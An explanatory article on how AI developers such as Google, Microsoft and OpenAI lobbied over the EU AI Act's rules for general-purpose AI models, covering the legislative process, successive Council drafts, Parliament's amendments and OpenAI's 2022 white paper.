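# How AI developers lobbied over the EU AI Act and its rules for general-purpose AI

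## The EU AI Act and how its rules on general-purpose AI were made

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence and the first broad law of its kind. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. These rules also apply to foreign companies, so a developer in California that puts a model on the EU market has the same duties as one in Paris. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has two stated aims, to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to keep AI products moving freely across a single market that differing national rules could break up.

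Most of the Act covers particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. A shorter chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Developers of these models have tried to shape the law since 2021, including after it passed.

### Who writes EU law, and where a company can reach them

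The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, can each amend it, and it becomes law only if both agree on the same text. The Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes up to three rounds of this process, though more than 85% of laws pass in the first round or at the very start of the second.

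Companies can start lobbying before any text exists, when the Commission runs public consultations and convenes expert groups. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate influence in Brussels, argues in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that technology firms pressed at this stage of the AI Act for companies to be allowed to assess their own high-risk products. This stage is also the best documented. According to the European Commission, commissioners, their close advisers and senior staff may discuss policy only with lobbyists on the EU's transparency register, and must publish information on those meetings.

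In Parliament the proposal goes to a committee, which appoints a rapporteur to draft Parliament's version and speak for it. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to coordinate its amendments. The European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* shows how much of the work these few people do, and lobbyists most need to see them. Parliament's co-rapporteurs for the AI Act were the Social Democrat Brando Benifei and the liberal Dragoș Tudorache. Members of Parliament declare their meetings with lobbyists, but a freedom-of-information request cannot reveal what anyone said in them.

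Lobbying in the Council is harder to track. A working party of national experts discusses the technical points, then the member states' ambassadors discuss the political ones, and the governments agree on a common position called a general approach. A company can try to influence this process through a ministry in any national capital or a country's diplomatic mission in Brussels. The Council measures listed by the EU Transparency Register cover contacts with the Council's secretariat, while national governments make their own arrangements for their missions. The news site PYMNTS reported that no data on lobby meetings in the Council were available for the AI Act, although Meta had announced that it was in touch with member states.

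Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, they usually settle the final text in trilogues, closed negotiations between small teams from the two institutions and the Commission. *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 973 such meetings between 2019 and 2024 (Del Monte, 2025). The negotiators work from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. Parliament and the Council must still vote on the result, but any amendment at that point reopens the deal, so the compromise text usually becomes law with little change.

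Outsiders have trouble following these negotiations. In an inquiry opened in 2015, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, accepted that negotiators need some room to deliberate but urged them to publish more of their documents. In 2018 an EU court ruled that the institutions may withhold documents from ongoing trilogues only case by case and with reasons. The practical problem is delay, since a document released after the deal comes too late for anyone who wanted to change it.

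Large companies can work around some of this. In 2023 Meta sent member states a 134-page table laid out like the negotiators' own, with "Meta's suggestion" in the fourth column. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) published the table, which was released after a request to the Swedish government. The same investigation found that meetings on AI with the Commission peaked in June and July 2023, right after Parliament had fixed its position. The Commission's formal role in a trilogue is to help Parliament and the Council agree, but Del Monte cites an expert who argued in 2020 that it often defends its own draft instead. If that is right, companies have good reason to keep talking to the Commission long after it has made its proposal.

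### The risk tiers

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the duties depend mainly on what a system is for.

The Act bans practices in its top risk category. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools, and building facial-recognition databases by scraping images from the internet. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, added in 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and applies from 2 December 2026.

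High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. A system can land in this tier because it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws already regulate, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is on a list that includes recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring. Its maker has to run a risk-management process, test the data for bias, write technical documentation before the system goes on sale, and monitor it afterwards. (These duties do not apply yet: a 2026 amendment moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.)

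Below that, some systems are subject only to transparency rules. Users must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. These rules applied from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). All other systems, which make up most of the AI on the market, face few or no duties.

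A company's duties under the Act depend on its role. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Suppose a software firm licenses a language model from OpenAI, builds a CV-screening tool on it, and sells the tool to a bank. OpenAI is the provider of the model. The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and also a "downstream provider" because it built that system on a model. The bank is the deployer.

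Companies do not always use the words this way. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) describes deployers as customers or partners who use its models in their own applications. It warns that such a customer can become a provider by putting its own trademark on the system or modifying it in ways the original maker did not intend. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers. So when a company proposes that "deployers" should be responsible for something, it may mean either the bank or the software firm.

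### How general-purpose AI got into the text

A law that regulates AI according to its use is hard to apply to a model that has no particular use. Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that the Commission's 2021 draft does not mention general-purpose AI, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time.

The Council took up the question in 2022. That December, days after the release of ChatGPT, it proposed that some of the high-risk requirements should also cover general-purpose systems, and left the Commission to work out later how they would apply. In June 2023, Parliament instead proposed separate duties for the developers of "foundation models", roughly what the final law calls general-purpose AI models, and did not treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. The trilogues began that month with the three institutions' positions incompatible,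 as the Commission's original proposal had not addressed general-purpose AI. By November, France, Germany and Italy were reportedly resisting any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting. The institutions reached a deal in December.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
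| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position and trilogues begin |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains its powers to enforce those duties |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the last three dates. Providers had to comply once the duties took effect, but the Commission could not penalise those that failed to until enforcement began a year later.

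### What the makers of general-purpose models must do

The final law keeps Parliament's basic idea of separate duties for models, whatever their eventual use. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many systems. The definition excludes models in research or development before release.

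Every provider of such a model has four main duties under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition:

- Keep technical documentation on the model, including how the company trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
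- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the opt-outs of rightsholders who do not want their work mined for data.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Only the summary has to be public. The technical documentation goes to regulators, who must keep it confidential, and trade secret protections apply to what customers receive. This partly explains why developers and rightsholders have argued so much over the summary. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the numbers that training produces) publicly available, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

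The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the many products built on one model. The main test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes they do if training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations.

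Providers of these models have the Article 53 duties and four more under Article 55. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can arise from the model's development, release or use. They must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Serious incidents include deaths and serious and irreversible disruptions of critical infrastructure. Providers must also ensure an "adequate" level of security for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

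### What the Act leaves to later documents

An engineer could not work from these articles alone, because they do not define what counts as "sufficiently detailed" or which tests reflect the state of the art. OpenAI wrote in July 2024, days before the Act entered into force, that further guidance and implementing legislation would have to define the law's scope, especially for models like its own.

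The Commission fills in some details of the rules itself. It issues guidelines on what counts as a general-purpose model and who counts as its provider, and the AI Office writes the template for summaries of training content. The Commission can also amend the annexes that list what the documentation must contain, without a new law.

The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies, civil society and others, gives more detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates it to 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright explain how to meet Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security explains how to meet Article 55. Providers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, but those that don't must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

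Technical standards are meant to replace the code eventually. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet its duties as far as the standard covers them.

None of these documents can cancel a duty in the Act. But a developer that lost the argument over whether to publish a training summary can still argue about how much goes into it, which may matter more to its lawyers. This stage also suits companies better than Parliament did, because the work is technical and slow, and few outsiders can spare staff for it. One participant in standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work takes hours every week, more time than most campaign groups can give, and that consultants can join without naming their clients. This is a single anonymous account, published by a group with a clear position. There is also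 a decent case for including developers, because most of the people who test the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. OpenAI took part in drafting the code and said it hoped its expertise would help to advance the Act's aims.

Technology companies continued lobbying after the law passed. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that they declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, often with AI regulation and the code on the agenda. The AI Office also holds "technical compliance dialogues" with the providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's page on its enforcement powers. These dialogues are supervision rather than lobbying, but they give the companies a regular opportunity to present their views on what the rules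 mean in practice.

Unfinished documents can also become a reason to amend the law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, says in its preamble that compliance was more burdensome than expected partly because standards for high-risk systems arrived late.

### The companies and what they stand to lose

Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models and also run cloud businesses that rent out computing power and sell access to models. The Act's duties on models apply to them as developers. Its duties on finished systems apply to their own products, such as search engines and office software, and to thousands of their cloud customers. These companies therefore care a great deal about where the law draws the line between a model and the system built on it.

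OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable cloud business. They mainly sell access to their models, so Articles 53 and 55 apply to their core product. They are tied to the first group through Microsoft's multibillion-dollar partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. They are also newer to Brussels. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* lists both among the recent arrivals adding to the growth in lobby spending. Meta fits neither group well. It makes most of its money from advertising, and it has released the weights of many of its models for download, which gives it a particular stake in the open-source exception.

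Of Europe's few model makers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany mattered most in the negotiations. They complain that the same duties burden a small company more than a large one. Duties that Google can hand to an existing compliance department could take up a large share of the staff at a firm like Mistral, which had eighteen people in late 2023. Unlike the American companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha also had home governments that wanted a national champion in AI.

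The last and largest group consists of manufacturers, banks and software firms that build on other companies' models. Some of the most prominent opposed strict rules for model makers, even though Article 53 entitles firms that build on the models to information they need and might not get by asking. In 2023 the chairman of Airbus, René Obermann, helped to start an open letter, which 150 European companies signed, warning that Parliament's text would bring disproportionate costs and liability for firms "developing and implementing" foundation models. The signatories may have expected model makers to pass the costs on, or to keep their best models out of Europe. But a firm that builds on someone else's model also has to answer for the result, and the lobbyists first fought over how much of that responsibility should stay with the model's maker.

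## Moving legal duties from model makers to their customers, 2021–2022

In the Commission's 2021 draft, the rules for a system depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider described in the instructions and sales material. If a company turned a language model into a hiring tool, the rules for hiring tools would apply. Under this approach, general-purpose AI needed no rules of its own. The Commission saw no need even to define it, "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained.

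The draft AI Act did not settle how much responsibility the company that trained a model should bear for a tool that a customer built by adapting the model. Google, Microsoft and several large industry associations spent much of 2022 arguing that the customer should be responsible.

### The Slovenian and French drafts

The national government holding the Council's six-month rotating presidency drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia wrote the first one in November 2021, after eighteen governments had sent comments. In its progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), Slovenia explained that it added an article on general-purpose AI because the technology could end up inside another company's system when the technology's maker had little or no influence over whether that system met the rules.

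Under Slovenia's proposed Article 52a, a company would have no duties merely for selling a general-purpose system. The reasoning, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), was that such a system had no intended purpose, so the high-risk rules did not apply to it. The duties would fall on whoever gave the system a high-risk purpose by selling it under their own name, building it into a product or using it for that purpose.

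France took over in January 2022 and reversed this. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 13 May, replaced Article 52a with three articles covering any general-purpose system that might serve as a high-risk system or as part of one. The maker would have to run a risk-management process, govern its training data, write technical documentation, supply instructions for use, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It would check its own compliance without an outside auditor. It would also have to give companies building high-risk products the information they needed to comply, but could protect its trade secrets.

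A maker could avoid the new duties by explicitly excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it acted in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. France also exempted micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from them.

The broad definition covered systems for "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation and answering questions. Mozilla (2022), which makes the Firefox browser, pointed out that such definitions would cover many ready-made models sold through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, such as models for detecting objects in images. These models were already widely used, so the cloud companies had far more at stake than a few experimental language models.

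When governments discussed the French text on 17 May, some welcomed it and others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the law, according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The Commission had changed its mind and now supported including general-purpose AI. Irina Orssich, who led the Commission's AI policy team, explained why at a webinar, according to Manelli's summary in *AI Regulation and its Impact on SMEs*. She said companies that use a general-purpose system may be unable to meet the high-risk rules because, unlike its maker, they were not involved in its design and development from the start.

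### The argument that risk lies in the use

Google had started arguing the opposite before the French text appeared. In April 2022 its vice president Marian Croak told a Google-sponsored Politico conference that the law needed to distinguish better between the responsibilities of "users, deployers and providers". She argued that the high-risk rules should apply to companies that adapt general-purpose models to high-risk tasks, not to the models themselves. Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei and the shadow rapporteur Axel Voss were also on the programme.

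On 11 July Google sent the Commission a paper objecting to the new proposals. In a passage that TIME quotes, it argued that general-purpose systems are "purpose neutral" and "not themselves high-risk", because nobody has designed them for a specific purpose. A language model that can rank job applicants can also suggest recipes. The danger to applicants appears only when someone uses the model to rank them, and that person decides which applicants it assesses and what happens to those it rejects. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, made the same point more bluntly, warning that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic" of a law based on risk.

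The companies also argued that a model maker could not comply. Google wrote that some of the high-risk requirements, including those on data governance and transparency, "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". In an open letter quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft told the Czech presidency, which followed the French one in July 2022, that there was no way to comply with any of the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. This objection is serious because whether training data represents the right people depends on whom the tool will assess and for what purpose. Similarly, an error rate that is acceptable for suggesting recipes would be unacceptable in medicine.

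(The two accounts of Microsoft's lobbying differ on one detail. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes to the same letter the line that there was "no need for the AI Act to have a specific section" on general-purpose AI. TIME attributes it to an industry group that Microsoft belongs to.)

A third argument was that the rules would be too burdensome. On 27 September, BSA (2022), a trade association for business software companies, published a statement it had organised with nine other associations. They urged the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI, which they said would place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on low-risk AI, discourage European companies from adopting the technology and damage open-source development. BSA later told Corporate Europe Observatory that general-purpose AI "is used mainly in low-risk cases". The French approach covered any system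 that might serve a high-risk use, as almost any capable language model might. If BSA was right, companies would have had to do paperwork for high-risk uses, such as hiring tools, that most of their customers would never build.

DigitalEurope, which represents the technology industry in Brussels, wanted the law to give "the right responsibilities to the right actor" and let companies divide the work by contract. Industry groups' *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022), posted on the website of the Czech industry confederation SP ČR, called for the Act to define developers and deployers separately, because "provider" and "user" did not fit the way companies build on each other's models. In September, OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper, and the US government gave the Czech presidency a non-paper with similar objections.

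### A hiring tool under the two proposals

The software firm in the earlier example, which builds a CV-screening tool on another company's language model, might have twenty employees. It sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back, but never sees the training data or the model's weights. Under both proposals it has to meet all the high-risk requirements, and it can do part of the work itself.

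| Requirement | What the firm can do alone | What it needs the model's maker for |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Check the CVs it uses for tuning and testing; measure whether the tool ranks women or older applicants lower | Finding out what the model learned from, and correcting gaps or bias in that data |
| Technical documentation | Describe its own software, instructions to the model, tests and results | A description of how the maker designed, trained and evaluated the model |
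| Accuracy and robustness | Measure errors on real applications; see whether a new page layout changes an applicant's rank | Fixing a fault inside the model; warning of updates that could change its behaviour |

Under the industry's proposal, the firm would be legally responsible for everything in the table, and the model's maker would have no legal responsibility for any of it. The firm would have to obtain the contents of the last column by contract. A bank or a car manufacturer might be able to negotiate such a contract, but a firm of twenty people would usually have to accept the model maker's standard terms.

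The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* goes through the draft law article by article and reaches much the same conclusion. The alliance, which represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, argued that these companies would have no access to the source data and could not complete the technical documentation, build accuracy and robustness into someone else's model, or guarantee that its maker had managed risks properly. It said they would depend entirely on the good faith of a few suppliers, most of them outside Europe. The alliance wanted the makers of the most advanced models to bring those models as close as possible to the EU's requirements before selling them, because one company could then do work that hundreds of customers would otherwise repeat.

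The French proposal would have required the model's maker itself to do the work in the last column and to pass on what the firm needed. The firm would still have carried a large share of the burden, because it would have had to test the finished tool and answer for it. Google was therefore exaggerating when it told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers".

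The French text would not always have helped the firm either. If the model's maker had validly ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, it would have owed the firm no information. Because of the exemption for small companies, a firm that bought its model from a European start-up, perhaps to support the digital sovereignty that the alliance hoped to promote, would also have had no legal right to the start-up's help.

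The claim that model makers could not comply was partly true of the data requirement. The Commission's draft called for training data that was complete and free of errors. Slovenia's progress report had already noted that this seemed almost impossible to achieve in most cases, and a model trained on billions of web pages will fail to meet it. But this is a reason to rewrite the requirement, since moving it to customers, who know even less about the data, makes it harder to meet. The industry's position is stronger on accuracy. A firm selling a hiring tool can measure how often the tool wrongly rejects qualified people without ever seeing the training data, and it is better placed to do so than Google is.

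### Replies to the "no known purpose" argument

France had anticipated the objection that a model has no purpose, and its text redefined the "intended purpose" of a general-purpose system as its possible use in a high-risk system. Makers would not have had to imagine every use, because the Act lists the high-risk ones. Catelijne Muller, who heads the responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, later proposed a narrower version to the German parliament, limited to uses that a maker could reasonably foresee. By 2022 it was easy to foresee that somebody would use a language model to sort job applications. Even so, testing one model for recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and the rest of the list, in every EU language, would have been a great deal of work.

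Critics also disputed the premise that risk arises only in use. If a model has learned from biased text that engineers are men, every recruitment tool built on it may have the same bias, and each customer will have to discover it separately. Timnit Gebru and other researchers argued in a policy brief that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* introduces the brief, which had more than 50 signatories. Google had dismissed Gebru, formerly co-lead of its ethical AI team, in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models.

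Both sides claimed to speak for small companies. Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) reports ALLAI's argument that exempting model makers could itself stifle innovation, which the industry had warned about, because start-ups would face compliance work they might be unable to do. Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations, nevertheless signed the BSA statement. The network's sponsors included Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. It said that it consults its member associations when forming its positions, and that many European start-ups would fall under the new duties too. Given the French exemption, that would be true mainly of larger start-ups.

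Sebastiano Toffaletti, the secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies had approached some firms in its network to sign the statement, and that the alliance had advised against it. The alliance also had an interest in the outcome, since its members stood to save money if Google and Microsoft did more of the compliance work. But the draft law supports its complaint in the case of firms that buy access to a model.

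### Parliament's competing amendments

The same dispute divided the European Parliament, whose members had filed thousands of amendments by mid-2022. Corporate Europe Observatory picked out the ones on general-purpose AI.

| Political group | Amendments | What the maker of a general-purpose system would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Greens and the Left | 1415, 1424, 1455 | The full high-risk duties, because the system's uses are "undetermined or indeterminate" |
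| European People's Party (centre-right) | 1976 | Risk management, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Renew (liberal) | 404 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 2284 | Nothing for the general-purpose system as such |

The Greens and the Left treated a model's lack of a known purpose as a reason for strict rules. Their amendments would have helped the CV-screening firm most, but they would also have treated a model as high-risk even if all its customers used it to write advertising copy. The European People's Party's position was close to the French proposal, though its list omitted technical documentation. Renew would have given the firm no help with the training data, where it needed help most.

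Corporate Europe Observatory notes that the argument made by members on the right of the Parliament, that duties should go to the appropriate company in the chain, "chimed with" what large technology companies were saying. It did, but that does not show who persuaded whom. Svenja Hahn and other Renew members said that their amendment followed a proposal by the Council. The conservatives' wording is almost identical to Slovenia's Article 52a, which had been circulating since November 2021, eight months before Google's paper. Lobbyists may have influenced the Slovenian draft too, but we cannot tell from the similarity of the amendments.

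### The Council postpones the rules

The Czech presidency had to reconcile governments that liked the French text with governments that wanted no rules for general-purpose AI. It kept the duties and postponed the details. Ministers adopted the resulting text, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), on 6 December.

On paper this text went further than the French one, because general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses would have had to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including the logging and human oversight that France had left out. But the requirements would have taken effect only once the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a detailed rule that it makes under powers in a law, subject to a vote by national representatives. The implementing act would have "specif[ied] and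 adapt[ed]" each requirement to general-purpose AI after a consultation and an impact assessment. The Commission would have had 18 months from the law's entry into force to adopt it. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so the deadline would have been February 2026.

The Council did not postpone makers' duty to cooperate with companies building high-risk products and give them the necessary information. This duty did not depend on the implementing act, although the Commission could use one to spell out what makers had to share. The CV-screening firm would have had a legal claim to some help, but would not have known what standard the model itself would eventually have to meet. Makers could still avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses, but the Council now specified that they had to exclude all such uses.

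Corporate Europe Observatory called the delay a victory for the large technology companies, but the industry did not treat it as one. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, opposed leaving such a central question to "the EU's administrative body". The companies had asked for the section on general-purpose AI to be left out, but it was included, and its most expensive provisions were still to be written.

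It is also unclear whether their lobbying produced the delay. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* notes that the idea had appeared in earlier Czech drafts. According to the Council of the EU (2022), the presidency was due to present one of these drafts on 29 September, with changes to "tailor" the requirements to general-purpose AI. BSA had published its statement two days before, too late to explain the change. Google's July paper came early enough to have had an influence, but several governments had opposed the French proposal since May, and postponement is a common way to keep such governments' support.

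### How ChatGPT undid the compromise

The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Czech text on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the text unchanged six days later. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's popularity took EU legislators by surprise.

ChatGPT posed a problem for the argument that whoever adapts a model should comply, because the public could use it directly, often with no software firm in between to take on the duties. Under Slovenia's Article 52a, a manager who pasted job applications into ChatGPT and asked for a ranking could have made their employer the legal provider of a high-risk system, while OpenAI had no legal duties for the model. People were also now using these systems every day, which made it harder to postpone the rules.

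Parliament had not yet fixed its position, though the Council had. Early in 2023, Parliament's negotiators set general-purpose AI aside to deal with separately and took a first step towards classing systems that generate human-like text as high-risk. In February, Corporate Europe Observatory still thought the final negotiations were "highly unlikely" to produce strict duties for general-purpose AI. But in June Parliament adopted duties for foundation models that were written into the text of the law itself and did not depend on a later implementing act.

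In the trilogues, the Council gave up most of its plan to leave the rules for general-purpose AI to later implementing acts. A Spanish presidency paper of 28 November 2023, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), proposed that the law itself require every maker of a general-purpose model to document it and inform the companies building on it. Implementing acts remained only for finished general-purpose systems that customers could use directly for a high-risk purpose. The final Act kept the direct duties on model makers, which took effect six months before the Commission's deadline under the Council's earlier plan. But the high-risk duties for a CV-screening tool still fall on the firm that builds the tool, as Google had wanted.

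## OpenAI's case against being classed as high-risk, 2022–2023

OpenAI agreed with Google and Microsoft that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put a general-purpose model to a high-risk use. It also made narrower requests of its own, which are unusually well documented. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on Commission documents that TIME had obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and TIME published OpenAI's white paper on the AI Act in full. OpenAI suggested legal wording for several of its requests in the white paper, so readers can compare those requests with the law almost line by line.

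### Two meetings and a white paper

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. According to the Commission's record, they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, and that more systems would fall into that category by default. They asked the Commission to clarify its risk framework and asked how they could help. An unnamed Commission source told Perrigo that the employees said they were aware of the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them, but that they never said what good regulation would look like.

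The white paper, seven pages long, followed in September and went to officials at both the Commission and the Council. It made four requests:

- no high-risk status by default for general-purpose systems
- no high-risk status for systems merely because their text or images could pass as human-made
- freedom to make safety updates without a new legal assessment
- narrower high-risk categories in education and employment

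On 31 March 2023, while Parliament was still working on its position, OpenAI showed officials ChatGPT's safety features. An employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", OpenAI's term for releasing a model and adjusting it as people use it. The company told officials that it could instruct the model not to answer questions such as how to make dangerous substances, but researchers had already shown that carefully written prompts could get around such instructions.

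### High-risk status by default

OpenAI believed it already qualified for the French draft's exemption, which covered makers that ruled out high-risk uses and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Customers could use GPT-3, its language model at the time, only through OpenAI's servers, so the company could review who signed up and act against repeated abuse. It would not support a customer that wanted GPT-3 to determine who was eligible for a job.

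OpenAI objected to the condition about misuse. A company that studied how people might misuse its model would be collecting the "sufficient reasons" that could lose it the exemption, while a company that never looked would not run that risk. OpenAI suggested that a company should keep the exemption if it ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

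OpenAI was right that the French clause had this incentive problem. But its own version would have let a maker keep its exemption while knowing that some customers were using its model to screen job applicants, as long as its countermeasures were "reasonable". The Council was not persuaded and kept the misuse condition in its December 2022 text.

Parliament's text and the final Act gave OpenAI more of what it wanted by setting separate duties for models instead of classing them as high-risk by default. Parliament's short list of duties included assessing risks, preventing illegal output and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported the separate category.

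Google, Microsoft, the US government and some academics took a similar view to OpenAI's. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes the American objection that risk-management duties for every general-purpose provider would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible, because a provider may not see how customers use its system. In *Regulating ChatGPT*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) argued that describing and reducing the risk of every imaginable high-risk use was both prohibitive and unnecessary, and that the rules should generally focus on deployed applications. They made an exception for discrimination, where they thought the law might apply to the model itself and address bias in the training data.

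The Commission returned to this question on 19 May 2026, when it published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. Under the draft, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. This is close to the French test that OpenAI wanted to soften in 2022.

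DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT are automatically high-risk. Its starting point is that the user determines the specific use and so may take on the provider's duties. This fits cases where the provider has clearly ruled out hiring decisions and a user makes them with the tool anyway. If the provider has advertised its chatbot as a recruitment assistant, the draft guidelines suggest that the provider is responsible. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

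### Text and images that pass as human-made

In April 2022 a draft report from two parliamentary committees proposed a new entry on the high-risk list. The entry would have covered systems whose text would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", and systems that produced convincing fake audio or video of real people. Almost any fluent paragraph from GPT-3 might have met the first description.

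OpenAI objected that the entry could make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E "inherently high-risk" because of what they could theoretically produce. It asked Parliament to drop the entry and rely instead on the transparency rules in Article 52 of the draft, amended if necessary. It suggested that these rules could require providers to watermark content or to be able to confirm whether their own system had generated it.

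OpenAI had the stronger argument here. The high-risk duties suit systems that help to decide what happens to a person, such as whether they get a loan. The problem with a text generator that can write a convincing restaurant review is deception, which labelling addresses more directly than a data-governance plan does. A fraudster can get around labelling by paraphrasing a watermarked text, but high-risk status would not have solved that either.

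The European Parliament's June 2023 amendments, published in the Official Journal the following January, left the entry out (European Parliament, 2024). Article 50 of the final Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, much as OpenAI had suggested.

This request matches the law more closely than any other in the white paper, but Parliament took a long time to grant it. *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, an essay from early 2023, describes a last-minute suggestion in Parliament to add text that could pass as human-written to the high-risk list, some months after OpenAI had asked for the opposite. In late April, the news service Table.Media reported that the rapporteurs had deleted an entry classing general-purpose AI as high-risk. By then ChatGPT had millions of users and other companies were releasing similar products,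 so OpenAI was far from the only company with a reason to want the entry removed.

### Safety updates without a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Commission's draft required a new assessment after any "substantial modification", meaning a change that affected the system's compliance or altered its intended purpose.

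OpenAI changed its systems constantly and feared that this rule would delay improvements. It gave the example of hate speech filters, which may need quick updates because hate speech changes as new social movements appear. It wanted to exempt changes made for safety reasons if nobody could reasonably expect them to harm health, safety or fundamental rights. If harm did appear, the provider would have to withdraw the change and complete a new assessment before trying again.

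Perrigo describes the process OpenAI wanted to avoid as a potentially lengthy assessment by EU officials. But the draft let providers of hiring and education tools assess their own systems, so the delay would have come mostly from their own testing and paperwork. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that it might never need a conformity assessment, because it mainly provided general-purpose systems. It was concerned about high-risk products that it or its customers might build.

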